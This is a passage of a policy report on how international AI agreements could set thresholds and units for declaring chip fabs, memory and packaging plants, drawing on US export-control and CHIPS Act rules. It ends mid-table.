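# Technical thresholds for declaring AI chip production capacity

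## What a chip production declaration must define

In a chip production declaration, a government lists the factories on its territory that can make computer chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and describes what those factories can produce. No international agreement requires one today, but several proposals for limiting AI would require something similar. Companies train and run the largest AI models on thousands of specialised chips, most of which come from a few fabrication plants, or fabs. Counting chips as they leave a fab is easier than finding them later in data centres around the world.

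Arms control offers a working model for declaring chip production. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most states report how much nuclear material they hold and where they keep it, and international inspectors check the reports, as Baker recounts in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). Nuclear material has a physical definition, but governments have not agreed on one for AI chips, and a fab can make phone processors and AI processors with the same machines. A chip declaration system therefore needs a declaration threshold, the technical or quantitative line above which a state must report a plant.

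### The missing annex

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a complete draft treaty. It was written for the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligent AI. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of AI training runs and track AI chips. Under Article VI, a Coalition Technical Body would monitor facilities "determined to be producing or potentially producing AI chips and relevant hardware", from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly. AI chip production would have to stop where monitoring is not feasible. The coalition's Executive Council could also cap the total number of AI chips made each year across all plants.

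The draft does not settle which plants fall under Article VI, although a lot depends on it. In bracketed notes, Scher and colleagues leave the definitions of production facilities, AI chips and relevant hardware to an annex, along with the list of production steps and the monitoring methods. They have not published the annex.

The definitions in Article II are of limited help. "Advanced computer chips" are chips made on a 28-nanometre process or anything more advanced. "AI chips" are the subset designed primarily for AI, and may also include other hardware that could be effectively repurposed for it. The 28 nm figure matters mainly for exports, because parties may not sell advanced chips, or the machines that make them, to outsiders without authorisation. It is not a declaration threshold. But if repurposed hardware can count as an AI chip, and a plant need only be "potentially producing"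 AI chips, a literal reading could cover every logic fab in the world at 28 nm or better.

That is almost certainly not the intention. In their notes on Article VI, Scher and colleagues expect monitoring to have small effects on other industries, and suggest starting with high-bandwidth memory, logic dies, the steps that follow them, and a few key inputs such as the most advanced lithography machines. They also concede that no clear line separates AI chips from other chips. For data centres, they avoid this problem by counting a cluster's total computing capacity, whatever its chips were designed for, and monitoring clusters above the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s. This method does not work for a fab, because the computing capacity it produces depends on what it prints on its wafers.

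Baker had faced the same difficulty two years earlier. In an appendix, he imagines an agreement under which states notify an international organisation of their cutting-edge AI chips and the machines that make them. He adds in a footnote that precisely which chips, equipment or data centres would need monitoring "is an open question".

The nearest attempt to close this gap, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025), slightly predates the MIRI draft. It proposes a global registry in which chip plants report their production volumes, technical specifications and sales. The first step in building the registry is to define a "high-performance AI chip", but the paper leaves that to a future working group, with industry speed tests as a possible yardstick. The paper is also inconsistent about who must register. One heading extends the duty to all chip production facilities,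 while the text beneath it limits the duty to manufacturers of qualifying chips. The list of equipment to track is more concrete and includes extreme ultraviolet lithography systems, machines for bonding chips together, and the tools for making high-bandwidth memory and advanced packages. That list could be turned into a rule that any plant owning one of these machines must declare, though Al Ramiah and colleagues do not propose this.

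Later work has not supplied the numbers either. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Six include some tracking of chip production, three include fab inspections and two include production caps. Four set numerical thresholds, all of which limit computation, either the operations used to train a model or the processing capacity of a cluster. None specifies a manufacturing process, memory type or packaging method. MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* of its draft restates Article VI and adds no definition of a plant.

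For now, any numerical thresholds have to come from other rules, mostly export-control and investment law. US investment rules, for instance, single out fabs that make logic chips at 16/14 nm or below, according to the law firm Pillsbury. But officials wrote such rules to decide who may buy, sell or invest, so the same thresholds may not suit a treaty register.

### One accelerator, several plants

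An AI accelerator, such as the Nvidia H100, is the finished device that goes into a server, and making one takes more than one factory.

Nvidia designs the chip for one particular manufacturing process and sends the finished layout to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that fabricates most advanced logic chips. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), explains how the fab then builds up the circuits layer by layer on silicon wafers 300 mm across. The fab coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shines ultraviolet light through a patterned mask, etches away the exposed pattern, and repeats the process through hundreds of steps. The product is a wafer full of logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that this happens roughly 16 weeks before the finished accelerator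 ships. Fabs of this class also make networking chips and processors for smartphones and PCs.

TSMC calls the H100's process 4N. It is a version of the company's 5-nanometre node, but no feature on the chip measures 4 or 5 nm. A node name is a label for a manufacturing generation, and each company picks its own labels, which is why people write "16/14 nm" for a single generation. Before that generation, most transistors were flat. From 16/14 nm down, most manufacturers raised the channel that carries the current into a fin (FinFET), and the newest processes surround the channel with the gate on all sides (gate-all-around). Both designs are non-planar. A laboratory can cut a chip open to check whether its transistors are flat, but it cannot verify a node name this way.

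The other term that will come up constantly is lithography, the printing step. The limit on what one exposure can print follows from a short formula:

smallest half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength ÷ NA

The half-pitch is half the distance at which a row of lines repeats. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can use, and k₁ is a process factor that cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use 193 nm light and have an NA of 1.35, so their minimum half-pitch is about 36 nm, with lines repeating every 71 nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use 13.5 nm light, and with the standard NA of 0.33 their minimum half-pitch is about 10 nm, with lines repeating every 20 nm. The half-pitches achieved in production are somewhat larger.

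The tightest wiring in a 7 nm-class chip repeats roughly every 40 nm, which is too fine for a single DUV exposure to print. A fab with only DUV scanners can still print it by multipatterning, which either splits one dense layer into several sparser ones or uses extra deposition and etching steps to multiply the lines. Each added step takes machine time and can introduce defects. Fine nodes are therefore more expensive to make without EUV scanners, which only ASML of the Netherlands produces, but the lack of one does not by itself rule them out.

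Meanwhile, a different company makes the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, supply it for AI chips. They start with DRAM dies, the same basic kind of memory used in laptops, phones and ordinary servers, then stack them and connect them vertically with through-silicon vias (TSVs), electrical connections that run through the silicon. A DRAM fab thus serves almost every kind of electronic device, while HBM goes almost exclusively to AI, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). It therefore makes a large difference whether a declaration covers all DRAM production or only HBM.

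About eight weeks before shipment, a packaging plant joins the logic die to the memory stacks. For the H100, TSMC uses a method called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), which sets the logic die beside six memory stacks on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring. Only five of the six stacks are switched on in the most common versions of the H100. Placing dies side by side like this is called 2.5D packaging, while 3D packaging stacks them on top of each other. Conventional packages cannot fit enough connections between processor and memory. Other methods can, such as Intel's EMIB, which replaces the full interposer with small bridges between neighbouring dies.

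Hybrid bonding is the technique most likely to confuse a drafter. It joins dies through direct copper-to-copper contacts instead of tiny solder bumps. Tom's Hardware reports that manufacturers use it in high volume on logic chips but have postponed it for memory. A treaty that defined advanced memory by hybrid bonding would currently fail to cover the HBM that matters for AI chips.

Technicians cut the wafer into dies and test them before packaging, then test the finished package at extreme temperatures and voltages. Contractors do much of this work for chips of all kinds. Manufacturers such as Hon Hai or Wistron then build the accelerators into servers, the last stage in the path that *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) traces for Nvidia's products.

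An accelerator passes through a logic fab, a memory fab, a packaging plant and one or more test sites, usually in more than one country. A declaration has to specify which of these count. It also has to define "a plant", because the boundary between plants can be unclear. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, describes two Chinese fabs that share an automated overhead track for wafers and work as one, but that US regulation treats as separate.

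### Declaring, reporting and inspecting

Proposals often run together three duties that a threshold could trigger, and the duties differ a good deal in what they cost.

Declaring capacity is the lightest obligation. The state says that a plant exists, where it is and what it can make, and updates the entry when something changes. Reporting output is an ongoing obligation to state how many wafers or dies the plant shipped each quarter and to which customers. If logic dies leave the fab about eight weeks before packaging, an auditor who compares the fab's and the packaging plant's reports for the same period will find a mismatch even when both are accurate.

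Accepting inspection is the most burdensome duty. Under the scheme in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), inspectors would determine how much a fab produces and whether its chips meet any agreed hardware rules. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) would also have them check that a plant has the manufacturing capacity it claims, so someone must first declare that capacity. Baker's list of possible measures at a fab gives an idea of the burden: instruments on the production machines, searches for undeclared equipment, checks of the building against its plans to find hidden rooms, and permanent monitoring of what enters and leaves.

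The inspection threshold, above which a declared plant is also open to routine inspection, can be well above the declaration threshold. There is a good argument for keeping the declaration threshold low. Baker distinguishes three ways to make AI chips in secret: a declared fab can under-report its output, it can hide extra machines, or a state can run a fab it never declared. The declaration threshold matters a great deal in the third case, because when every capable plant must be declared, finding an undeclared one is enough to establish a violation. A register limited to the most advanced plants would let a state legally leave out a less advanced fab, and other states would then have to prove what it had been making.

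The number of plants involved may be manageable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports fewer than two dozen facilities for chips below 14 nm as of 2023. That figure excludes older logic fabs and doesn't indicate how many packaging and test plants there are. *The Closing Window* (2026) treats this concentration as an asset that governments should actively protect, since every state that acquires its own fabs adds more sites to monitor.

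### Two errors

A threshold is too narrow if it misses plants that could make a meaningful amount of AI compute. A rule that covered only fabs with EUV scanners would include the plants that make Nvidia's chips but miss SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes Huawei's Ascend AI chips on 7 nm-class processes with DUV equipment. SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, and that a modest expansion of Ascend production would need at most 20,000 wafers a month. The United States would not accept a rule that exempts China's main producer of AI dies.

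A threshold can also be too broad and fill the register with plants and chips that have nothing to do with AI. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply, but only about 12% of its 3–5 nm logic production. Most of the rest of that logic production went into phones, PCs and networking equipment. Older nodes supply cars, industrial machinery and power electronics, and hardly any of their output will be used to train AI models.

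The burden of an overly broad definition depends on what must be declared. Scher and colleagues think that only two or three plants run the TSMC node used for most AI chips, so listing them all would be little work, even if most of their wafers become phone processors. Reporting every chip design those plants produce would be more work and would reveal commercially sensitive information. An unnecessary entry adds paperwork and sacrifices some secrecy, but a missing plant could undo the agreement, which favours a broad definition when plants only need to be declared. The same reasoning does not obviously apply to inspections, because inspectors sent to phone-chip fabs have less time for more important sites.

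### Four places to draw the line

The candidates for a declaration threshold come down to four, which a treaty could also combine:

- Process node: a plant declares if it can manufacture at or beyond a stated generation.
- Chip performance: a plant declares if it makes chips above a stated computing speed. This is less impractical than it may seem, since foundries see a good deal of their customers' designs, and outside analysts can infer performance by taking a chip apart, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out.
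- Memory and packaging: a plant declares if it makes HBM or joins it to processors.
- Quantity: the volume of output decides whether a plant declares, and how much else it has to accept.

The most basic disagreement is over whether a declaration should cover what a plant could make or what it does make. Node rules are based on capability. Performance rules are based on the product, so a fab that makes only phone processors stays off the register until it switches to AI chips. Switching would require new masks and a new chip design, which IAPS says takes a year or longer, but not necessarily new machines. Memory and packaging rules fall somewhere in between, because the equipment is more specialised. A quantity rule has to be combined with one of the others, which defines what to count.

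The remaining questions are mostly empirical. They are how much AI compute a determined state could get from plants below each line, how many ordinary chips each line would cover, and how long each line would remain appropriate. AI chips are changing. Nvidia's Rubin generation moves to 3 nm, and memory rose from 52% to 63% of the component cost of AI chips between early 2024 and late 2025, according to Epoch AI. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body may propose new definitions, and either the United States or China may veto them. The body's director can impose urgent changes for thirty days without waiting for approval, but only to the training thresholds, the cluster limit and the boundaries of restricted research, not to the definition of a chip plant.

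## Units for stating chip production capacity

A government that registers a fab also has to state its capacity, which it could measure by the wafers that enter the fab, the working dies that come out, the memory stacks, the finished accelerators, or the computing power of those accelerators. Wafers are the easiest to count, but they provide little information about AI chip production. The later units are more informative, but they are harder to check and reveal more about a company's business.

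### Wafers

The industry usually states a fab's size in wafer starts per month. The fab's production software records wafer starts, and the in-line instruments that Baker imagines at cutting-edge fabs could give inspectors an independent count.

Even outsiders can estimate TSMC's wafer shipments fairly closely. The company publishes its revenue from each node, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* divides that revenue by an estimated wafer price, $17,000 to $22,000 at 3 nm. For each quarter of 2025, the resulting estimate of TSMC's 3 nm shipments was between 4% and 13% higher than SemiAnalysis's. A wafer declaration would expose the average price TSMC charges, which is secret, because anyone who had the exact count could divide the published revenue by it. The method doesn't work for a fab that publishes no revenue by node.

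Inspectors on site would make a false wafer count hard to sustain, but a state could usually make more AI chips without falsifying the count, by printing them on wafers that used to carry phone processors. A treaty would also have to specify when a wafer is counted. Epoch AI counts a logic wafer when the fab finishes it, about ten weeks before the accelerator ships, because TSMC's revenue figures are based on shipments. Counting wafer starts would put the same wafer in an earlier quarter, and in a growing fab the two totals would always differ.

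Some older fabs use smaller wafers, which can be converted to 300 mm equivalents by area, so a 200 mm wafer counts as 0.44 of a 300 mm wafer. Advanced logic fabs already use 300 mm wafers, so the conversion only matters if the declaration threshold covers much older plants. The conversion doesn't adjust for process node, and a national total that counts a 28 nm wafer the same as a 3 nm wafer would be close to meaningless.

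### Dies, memory stacks and packages

Counting only good dies, those that pass testing, removes part of this problem. The number depends on yield, the share of dies on a wafer that work, which Epoch AI puts at 50–85% for advanced nodes, with larger dies at the lower end. The foundry and its customer know the actual yield but guard it closely because it reveals production costs and how well the process is running. Good dies are also the easiest unit to falsify. A fab could record working dies as scrap and ship them elsewhere, so inspectors would have to retest the rejects or watch workers destroy them. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors sample chips partway through production to confirm that they contain agreed hardware features. A similar sample could support a yield estimate, provided the fab did not choose the wafers. "Good" also needs a definition, because a die with a few faulty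 cores can still go into a slower product.

HBM makers could declare the number of stacks they ship. This is easy to organise because there are only three main suppliers, but the number of stacks in each accelerator is public, so a rival could work out how many accelerators a customer such as Nvidia plans to build. Stacks also hold different amounts of memory. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung exported about 7 million stacks to Chinese companies in December 2024, just before US controls took effect. If those held 16 GB each, as Epoch AI assumes, they would supply 1.75 million of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips. The same number of gigabytes would supply fewer than 400,000 of Nvidia's B300s. A cap on the number of stacks would encourage manufacturers to make each one larger and faster.

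Total memory bandwidth, the rate at which all the memory together can deliver data, accounts for speed as well. Epoch AI calculates it by multiplying shipments of each accelerator by that accelerator's known bandwidth. Nvidia reports sales of the H100 and H200 together, although their memory differs, so Epoch AI has to model the shift from one to the other using six public data points. Declaring production by chip model would solve this problem, but a memory factory could not complete such a declaration alone, because the bandwidth in use depends on the accelerator that receives the memory stacks.

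If capacity is stated in finished packages, an inspector can count the same objects at the packaging plant and again in a data centre. Counting them is much harder for outsiders. Epoch AI's estimate for Google's AI chips (TPUs) in the first quarter of 2026 was 441,000, with a 90% range from 261,000 to 628,000. Sales figures also leave out chips that a company has built but not sold. After the United States restricted exports of Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, Nvidia wrote down $1.9 billion of inventory, which Epoch AI estimates at 600,000 to 700,000 chips.

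A state that declares its capacity in packages could game the count by putting more silicon in each package. It could also stockpile unpackaged dies, declare no packages, and assemble them later. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, some of Nvidia's unfinished Blackwell chips in late 2025 were at this stage, having used logic wafers but no memory or packaging capacity. The natural check on such stockpiles would be the inventory audits that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* includes in fab inspections.

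### Computing power

H100-equivalents measure chip output by computing power, which is what an AI agreement is meant to limit. Epoch AI's sales data compare chips by their peak speed on 8-bit operations, so 215,200 of Nvidia's older A100s count as 67,855 H100-equivalents, or a little under a third each. The unit is closely related to total processing performance, the measure used in US export controls.

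The number of chips shipped and their total computing power can diverge quickly. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The number of chips rose about 65% from the previous quarter, while their total computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. A cap on the number of chips would not have accounted for a good part of that increase in computing power.

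An inspector has to calculate H100-equivalents by counting packages, identifying the model and multiplying by its rated speed, which is public for commercial chips but might be secret for a state's own designs. A manufacturer could also limit a chip's speed in firmware, declare the lower figure and lift the limit later. Ratings also depend on the number format. Scher and colleagues would allow their treaty's technical body to restrict the numerical precision at which chips operate, to help distinguish AI work from other work. A chip barred from 8-bit arithmetic would still keep its full 8-bit rating unless someone changed the definition.

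Peak speed is also a poor guide to how well a chip performs inference, which means running a finished model. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, proposes an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. On that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. H100-equivalents are probably good enough for an agreement that limits training runs, but an agreement that covers how many AI agents a state can run would also need a measure of memory bandwidth.

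### The CHIPS Act definition

US law already defines chip production capacity, though for a different purpose. Under the CHIPS Act of 2022, the US government subsidises semiconductor plants. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibition on certain expansion transactions* bars recipients, for ten years after an award, from significant transactions that materially expand their chip production in a "foreign country of concern", such as China, with some exceptions for older chips. To enforce this rule, officials had to define capacity and decide how much growth is material.

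Their answer is in 15 CFR 231.117, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Semiconductor manufacturing capacity* (2023). It gives each kind of plant its own unit:

- wafers per year for a plant that makes blank wafers
- wafer starts per year for a fab
- stacked wafers per year for a fab whose wafers are designed to be bonded to one another
- packages per year for a packaging plant

The entry for bonded wafers came from companies that commented on the draft rule. A fab that bonds wafers together finishes far fewer stacks than the number of wafers it starts, so counting wafer starts overstates its output. A treaty would need a similar correction if AI chips came to rely on bonded wafers.

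Companies also asked to state capacity per year instead of per month, arguing that an annual figure would avoid giving too much weight to one unusually high or low month. NIST, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs the subsidy programme, agreed in its final rule, *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023). An annual figure suits a mature fab whose output rises and falls with demand, but it suits AI chips less well because their output has mostly risen. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, output in the last quarter of a year is about a third above the year's quarterly average, so an annual figure is already too low when a state files it.

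The rule treats growth of more than 5% as a material expansion, but only if it comes from a new cleanroom, production line or other physical space. The draft also counted new equipment. Companies objected that fabs constantly replace machines and that ordinary upgrades would put them in breach. NIST accepted this, reasoning that cleanroom space indicates a plant's capacity, does not usually fluctuate as wafer starts do, and is much easier to monitor. It refused to raise the 5% figure, which it considered enough to allow for routine upgrades.

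The September 2023 text mistakenly referred only to expanding "an existing facility", which could be read as excluding entirely new fabs. In December, NIST amended it so that any new facility counts as a material expansion, whatever its size.

The rule's choice of units would work well enough in a treaty, as would the practice of writing each plant's starting capacity into the agreement. The space test is more doubtful. It works for a subsidy programme meant to stop a company from building more fabs in China, but under an AI agreement, a state could turn a phone-chip fab into an AI-chip fab by installing better machines, without adding space.

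### From wafers to H100-equivalents

To compare plants that declare in different units, a treaty body would need a conversion formula. Epoch AI uses one in reverse, starting from chip sales and working back to the wafers, memory and packaging they consumed. Run forwards, it looks like this:

AI compute per year = smallest of (L, M, P) × packaging yield × performance per package

L = wafers × share used for AI × gross dies per wafer × die yield ÷ dies per package

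M = HBM stacks available ÷ stacks per package

P = packaging wafers × packages per packaging wafer

The available logic dies are enough for L packages, the available memory for M, and the available packaging capacity for P. An accelerator needs all three inputs, so the number of packages is limited to the smallest of L, M and P.

Take a hypothetical leading-edge fab that starts 25,000 wafers a month, or 300,000 a year, and can make a die of 814 mm², the size of the H100's. A standard approximation for the number of whole dies on a round wafer is

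gross dies = πd² ÷ 4S − πd ÷ √(2S)

where d is the usable diameter and S the area of the die. The second term subtracts the dies that the edge of the wafer cuts off. With 3 mm lost all round, d is 294 mm and the result is 83.4 − 22.9, or about 60 dies. Each package holds one die, and each die counts as one H100-equivalent. Before any limit from memory or packaging, the fab's potential output in millions of H100-equivalents a year is:

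| Share of wafers used for AI | 50% yield | 70% yield | 85% yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 6.3 | 7.7 |
| 100% | 9.0 | 12.6 | 15.3 |

For the same declared number of wafers, the table's lowest and highest figures for AI chip output differ by a factor of 17. Yield accounts for a factor of 1.7, and the share of wafers used for AI accounts for the other factor of ten. That share is a business decision, which the fab's owner or its government can change.

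That share is also easy to misjudge from outside. Epoch AI's two estimates for 2025, which date the wafers differently, put the four largest AI chip designers at roughly 10% and 12% of advanced logic production. Yet *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues* (Morgan, 2026) reports that AI chips bring in around a third of TSMC's revenue. The revenue and production figures cover different periods and different sets of chips, but anyone who used the revenue share to estimate the wafer share would probably get a number that is far too high.

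Epoch AI estimates that AI chips totaling about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025. A single fab with less than a tenth of the world's 3–5 nm production could, in theory, make more than half that amount in a year.

It could not do so in practice, because of limits on packaging (P) and memory (M). An H100 package holds the logic die and six memory stacks of about 121 mm² each, so it needs at least 1,540 mm², and about 27 packages fit on a packaging wafer. Packaging 12.6 million dies would take some 467,000 of these wafers a year, more than the 377,000 that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia used in 2025. The packages would also need about a billion gigabytes of memory. At the $12–15 a gigabyte that Epoch AI uses for an older generation of HBM, this memory would cost the equivalent of over a third of the $35 billion HBM market in 2025. By the end of that year, the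 four big designers were already taking 97% of supply.

Suppose instead that the fab's country has one packaging plant, which can process 5,000 wafers a month. Then P is about 1.6 million packages a year. At a 70% yield, 13% of the fab's wafers would fill that plant's capacity, and the dies from any further wafers would go unpackaged. Packaging with the mature version of TSMC's process ruins another 1–5% of the dies.

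For packaging plants, packaging wafers per year would be a steadier measure than packages per year, the unit in the CHIPS rule. Only about 13 packages with two dies of this size and eight memory stacks would fit on a packaging wafer. A plant that switched to these larger accelerators would therefore report half as many packages per year, although it had lost no capacity.

For this fab, the 5% allowance is 15,000 wafers a year. At a 70% yield, and with enough memory and packaging, those wafers would make 630,000 H100-equivalents. Under the MIRI draft, monitoring of a data centre starts at 16 H100-equivalents, so growth that is immaterial for a subsidy contract could be very material for an AI treaty. Improving yield from 70% to 75% would also add more than 5% to output with no change to the building.

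The performance term varies as well. The A100's die is about as large as the H100's, but it is an older design made on a 7 nm process. With the same yield and number of wafers, a fab making A100s would produce less than a third as many H100-equivalents as a fab making H100s. This is one reason to calculate the output of fabs without EUV machines separately.

### Installed, current and convertible capacity

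So far, "capacity" has covered several different things. When NIST drafted its rule, companies pointed out that most fabs do not always run at their designed level, and that a plant still ramping up can run far below it. An AI agreement has to distinguish three quantities.

Installed capacity is what a plant could make with its present space and machines at full use. A state should give this figure when it first registers a plant. The figure changes slowly, so an annual update would be enough, stated in wafer starts by node or in packaging wafers. Inspectors can compare it with the floor area and machines they find, without knowing whose chips the plant is making.

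Current output is what the plant actually makes. Chip tracking requires a figure for it, as does a yearly cap on AI chips of the kind allowed by the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues. The best unit for both is the number of finished packages of each model, from which H100-equivalents can be calculated. Under Article VII of the draft, parties accept continuous on-site verification of chip use at declared data centres, and the inspectors there will want to match chips against factory records. They should expect gaps, since Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were operating, if chips take three months to go from sale to use. The rest would have been in transit, in storage or awaiting installation, and chips at that stage would be the easiest to divert.

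Convertible capacity is how much AI compute a plant could make within a given time if its owner gave AI priority. Any figure for it needs to include that time. The measure matters most for an agreement that halts or caps production, because the other parties need to know how much a state that left the agreement could make before they could respond.

A fab that already has the masks for an AI chip can immediately allocate more wafers to that chip. The first additional accelerators would ship about ten weeks after the fab finishes those wafers, so probably within half a year. Switching between generations of AI chip is also fairly easy. The think tank IFP notes that Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips compete for much of the same memory, logic and packaging capacity, so banning only the newer generation would free capacity for the older one. A fab that has only made phone processors needs a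 new design first, which takes a year or more.

Packaging capacity can also change within a year. According to industry figures collected by Epoch AI, TSMC could process 13,000 to 16,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. Its capacity is projected to reach 90,000 to 110,000 by the end of 2026. An estimate of convertible capacity for the year ahead based on constant packaging capacity would have been far too low in both 2024 and 2025. TSMC expanded with willing suppliers and plenty of money, and a state cut off from foreign equipment would presumably be slower.

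Unlike the other two quantities, convertible capacity is a forecast, and each state has an incentive to understate its own. It would be safer for states to declare what inspectors can check (wafer starts by node, packaging wafers, HBM production and stocks of unpackaged dies) and for the treaty's technical body to make the forecast, using one published set of assumptions for every country.

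## The case for declaring every plant at 16/14 nm and below

A wide process threshold would require a state to declare every plant that can make logic chips at 16/14 nm or below, or with non-planar transistors, whatever the plant is making. No published treaty proposal contains this rule. The wording comes from US export controls, so the case for using it in a treaty has to draw on US officials' reasoning and the record of the Chinese fabs they were trying to restrain.

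### What a plant can make

SMIC's record is probably the best argument for declaring plants by what they can make rather than what they currently make. In July 2022 TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart, found that SMIC was shipping chips built with 7 nm technology. The Taipei Times (2022) reported that they were for mining bitcoin. By October 2024 SMIC was also using its 7 nm-class processes for Huawei's Kirin 9000S phone processor and Ascend 910B AI accelerator, according to *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024). A register limited to plants that make AI chips might well have omitted these lines in 2022, although SMIC had already done the hard part by getting a 7 nm process to work.

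A fab can also switch products faster than a treaty body is likely to react. Under the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, states update their registers of chip clusters at least every 90 days. If fabs reported on the same timetable, a plant with 25,000 wafer starts a month could start 75,000 wafers between updates. At a 70% yield, that is enough for about 3 million dies the size of the H100's. A state could store the dies until it had the memory and packaging.

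The argument is somewhat weaker because making a chip requires a finished design and masks, which can take a year or more. But engineers do design work on computers, often at another company, so an inspector at the fab would not see it.

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that an agreement has to control any capacity large enough to break it. They apply this mostly to computing clusters, but for fabs it also favours a rule based on what the machines can do.

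### The US definition

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, introduced the term "advanced-node integrated circuit" in October 2023. In the text in force on 11 August 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms*, a logic chip falls under the term if it meets either of two criteria:

- it uses a non-planar transistor architecture
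- its production technology node is 16/14 nm or less

Memory chips have separate criteria, and the bureau rewrote those for DRAM in December 2024 without touching the logic criteria.

A note ties the node criterion to the node ranges in the 2016 edition of the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, an industry forecast, rather than to the manufacturer's own label. That helps, but someone still has to decide where each company's process belongs on the roadmap, and companies have an interest in the answer.

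The Chinese memory maker CXMT, for example, left the scope of US controls without changing its factory's process, according to two accounts. The controls of October 2022 covered DRAM with a half-pitch of 18 nm or less, which included CXMT's process. Patel and colleagues report that the 2023 rules put CXMT outside the controls by changing how half-pitch is calculated, and that the company also renamed its node from 17 or 18.5 nm to 19 nm. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) reports instead that CXMT recalculated its own chip features to fall outside the controls.

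The transistor criterion makes it much harder to avoid declaring a logic plant by renaming its process. A company can call a FinFET process 20 nm, but cutting the chip open will still reveal the fins. Intel's 22 nm process, which brought FinFETs into mass production more than a decade ago, meets the US definition despite its name. The node criterion is still useful for covering flat-transistor processes at 14 nm or below.

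The change in transistor shape also makes 16/14 nm a less arbitrary threshold than most. Another US rule, the CHIPS Act's limits on expansion in China, uses an older generation. For those limits, the eCFR's *Legacy semiconductor* classes a logic chip as legacy if it has a planar transistor and belongs to the 28 nm generation or older. A planar 20 nm chip is therefore neither legacy under the subsidy rule nor advanced under the export rule. A treaty threshold just below 28 nm would cover more plants, but it would be harder to check because it would not coincide with the change in transistor shape.

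The US text defines chips, and a fab comes under the related controls when it produces them. That part would not carry over to a treaty rule about capability, which would have to define plants. The Bureau of Industry and Security comes closest to doing this with a warning sign for equipment suppliers in its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). If a supposedly non-advanced fab orders tools for advanced nodes that it would not need at its stated technology level, the supplier has to treat the order as a sign that the fab makes advanced chips or intends to.

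Capability would have to be defined carefully. Some tools strongly suggest it, such as plasma-doping machines that can treat the sidewalls of fins. But the bureau groups plasma doping with less advanced DUV scanners and some annealing and cleaning equipment, all of which also have legitimate uses at older nodes. If owning such tools were enough, many 28 nm fabs would have to declare. A more workable rule might require a declaration from any plant that has ever produced a qualifying chip, even in a trial run, and let the technical body question a plant whose tools don't match its stated node.

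### Who can verify the node

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) explained why it was giving more weight to process node. Its existing controls on AI chips were based on performance, and it expected foundries to notice when a customer ordered a chip above the limit. One warning sign was a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. The bureau had since concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the limit. A customer could order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have a packaging contractor build it into a faster product. Contracts could prevent the foundry from examining the design file, and performance is hard to judge even with the file.

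The node, by contrast, is "immediately verifiable by the foundry" because the foundry runs the process. False descriptions were a real risk. Patel and colleagues reported that Huawei had obtained thousands of leading-edge wafers from TSMC through Sophgo, another Chinese chip company.

The bureau's reasoning only partly applies to a treaty. The US scheme relies on the foundry to check the chip designer. Under a treaty, the foundry or its government may make a false declaration, so other states need a way to check the node from outside rather than trusting the foundry to verify it.

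Taking a chip apart can show, up to a point, which process made it. TechInsights identified SMIC's 7 nm process from a product on sale. SemiAnalysis later took apart a Kirin 9030 phone processor, made on SMIC's newer N+3 process, and compared it with a MediaTek chip made on TSMC's N6. It judged the two processes comparable. But both firms needed a chip in hand, and a state that built AI chips only for its own data centres might never sell one. A treaty would therefore need to give inspectors the right to take samples from the production line. With a sample, they could quickly settle the 16/14 nm question by checking the transistors for fins, but there is no equally simple test at the finer nodes.

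### Drawing the line at 7 nm, 5 nm or EUV

Narrower process thresholds would shorten the register. The table shows which of four processes used for AI chips each threshold would cover.

| Process and AI chip | 16/14 nm or non-planar | 7 nm | 5 nm | EUV use |
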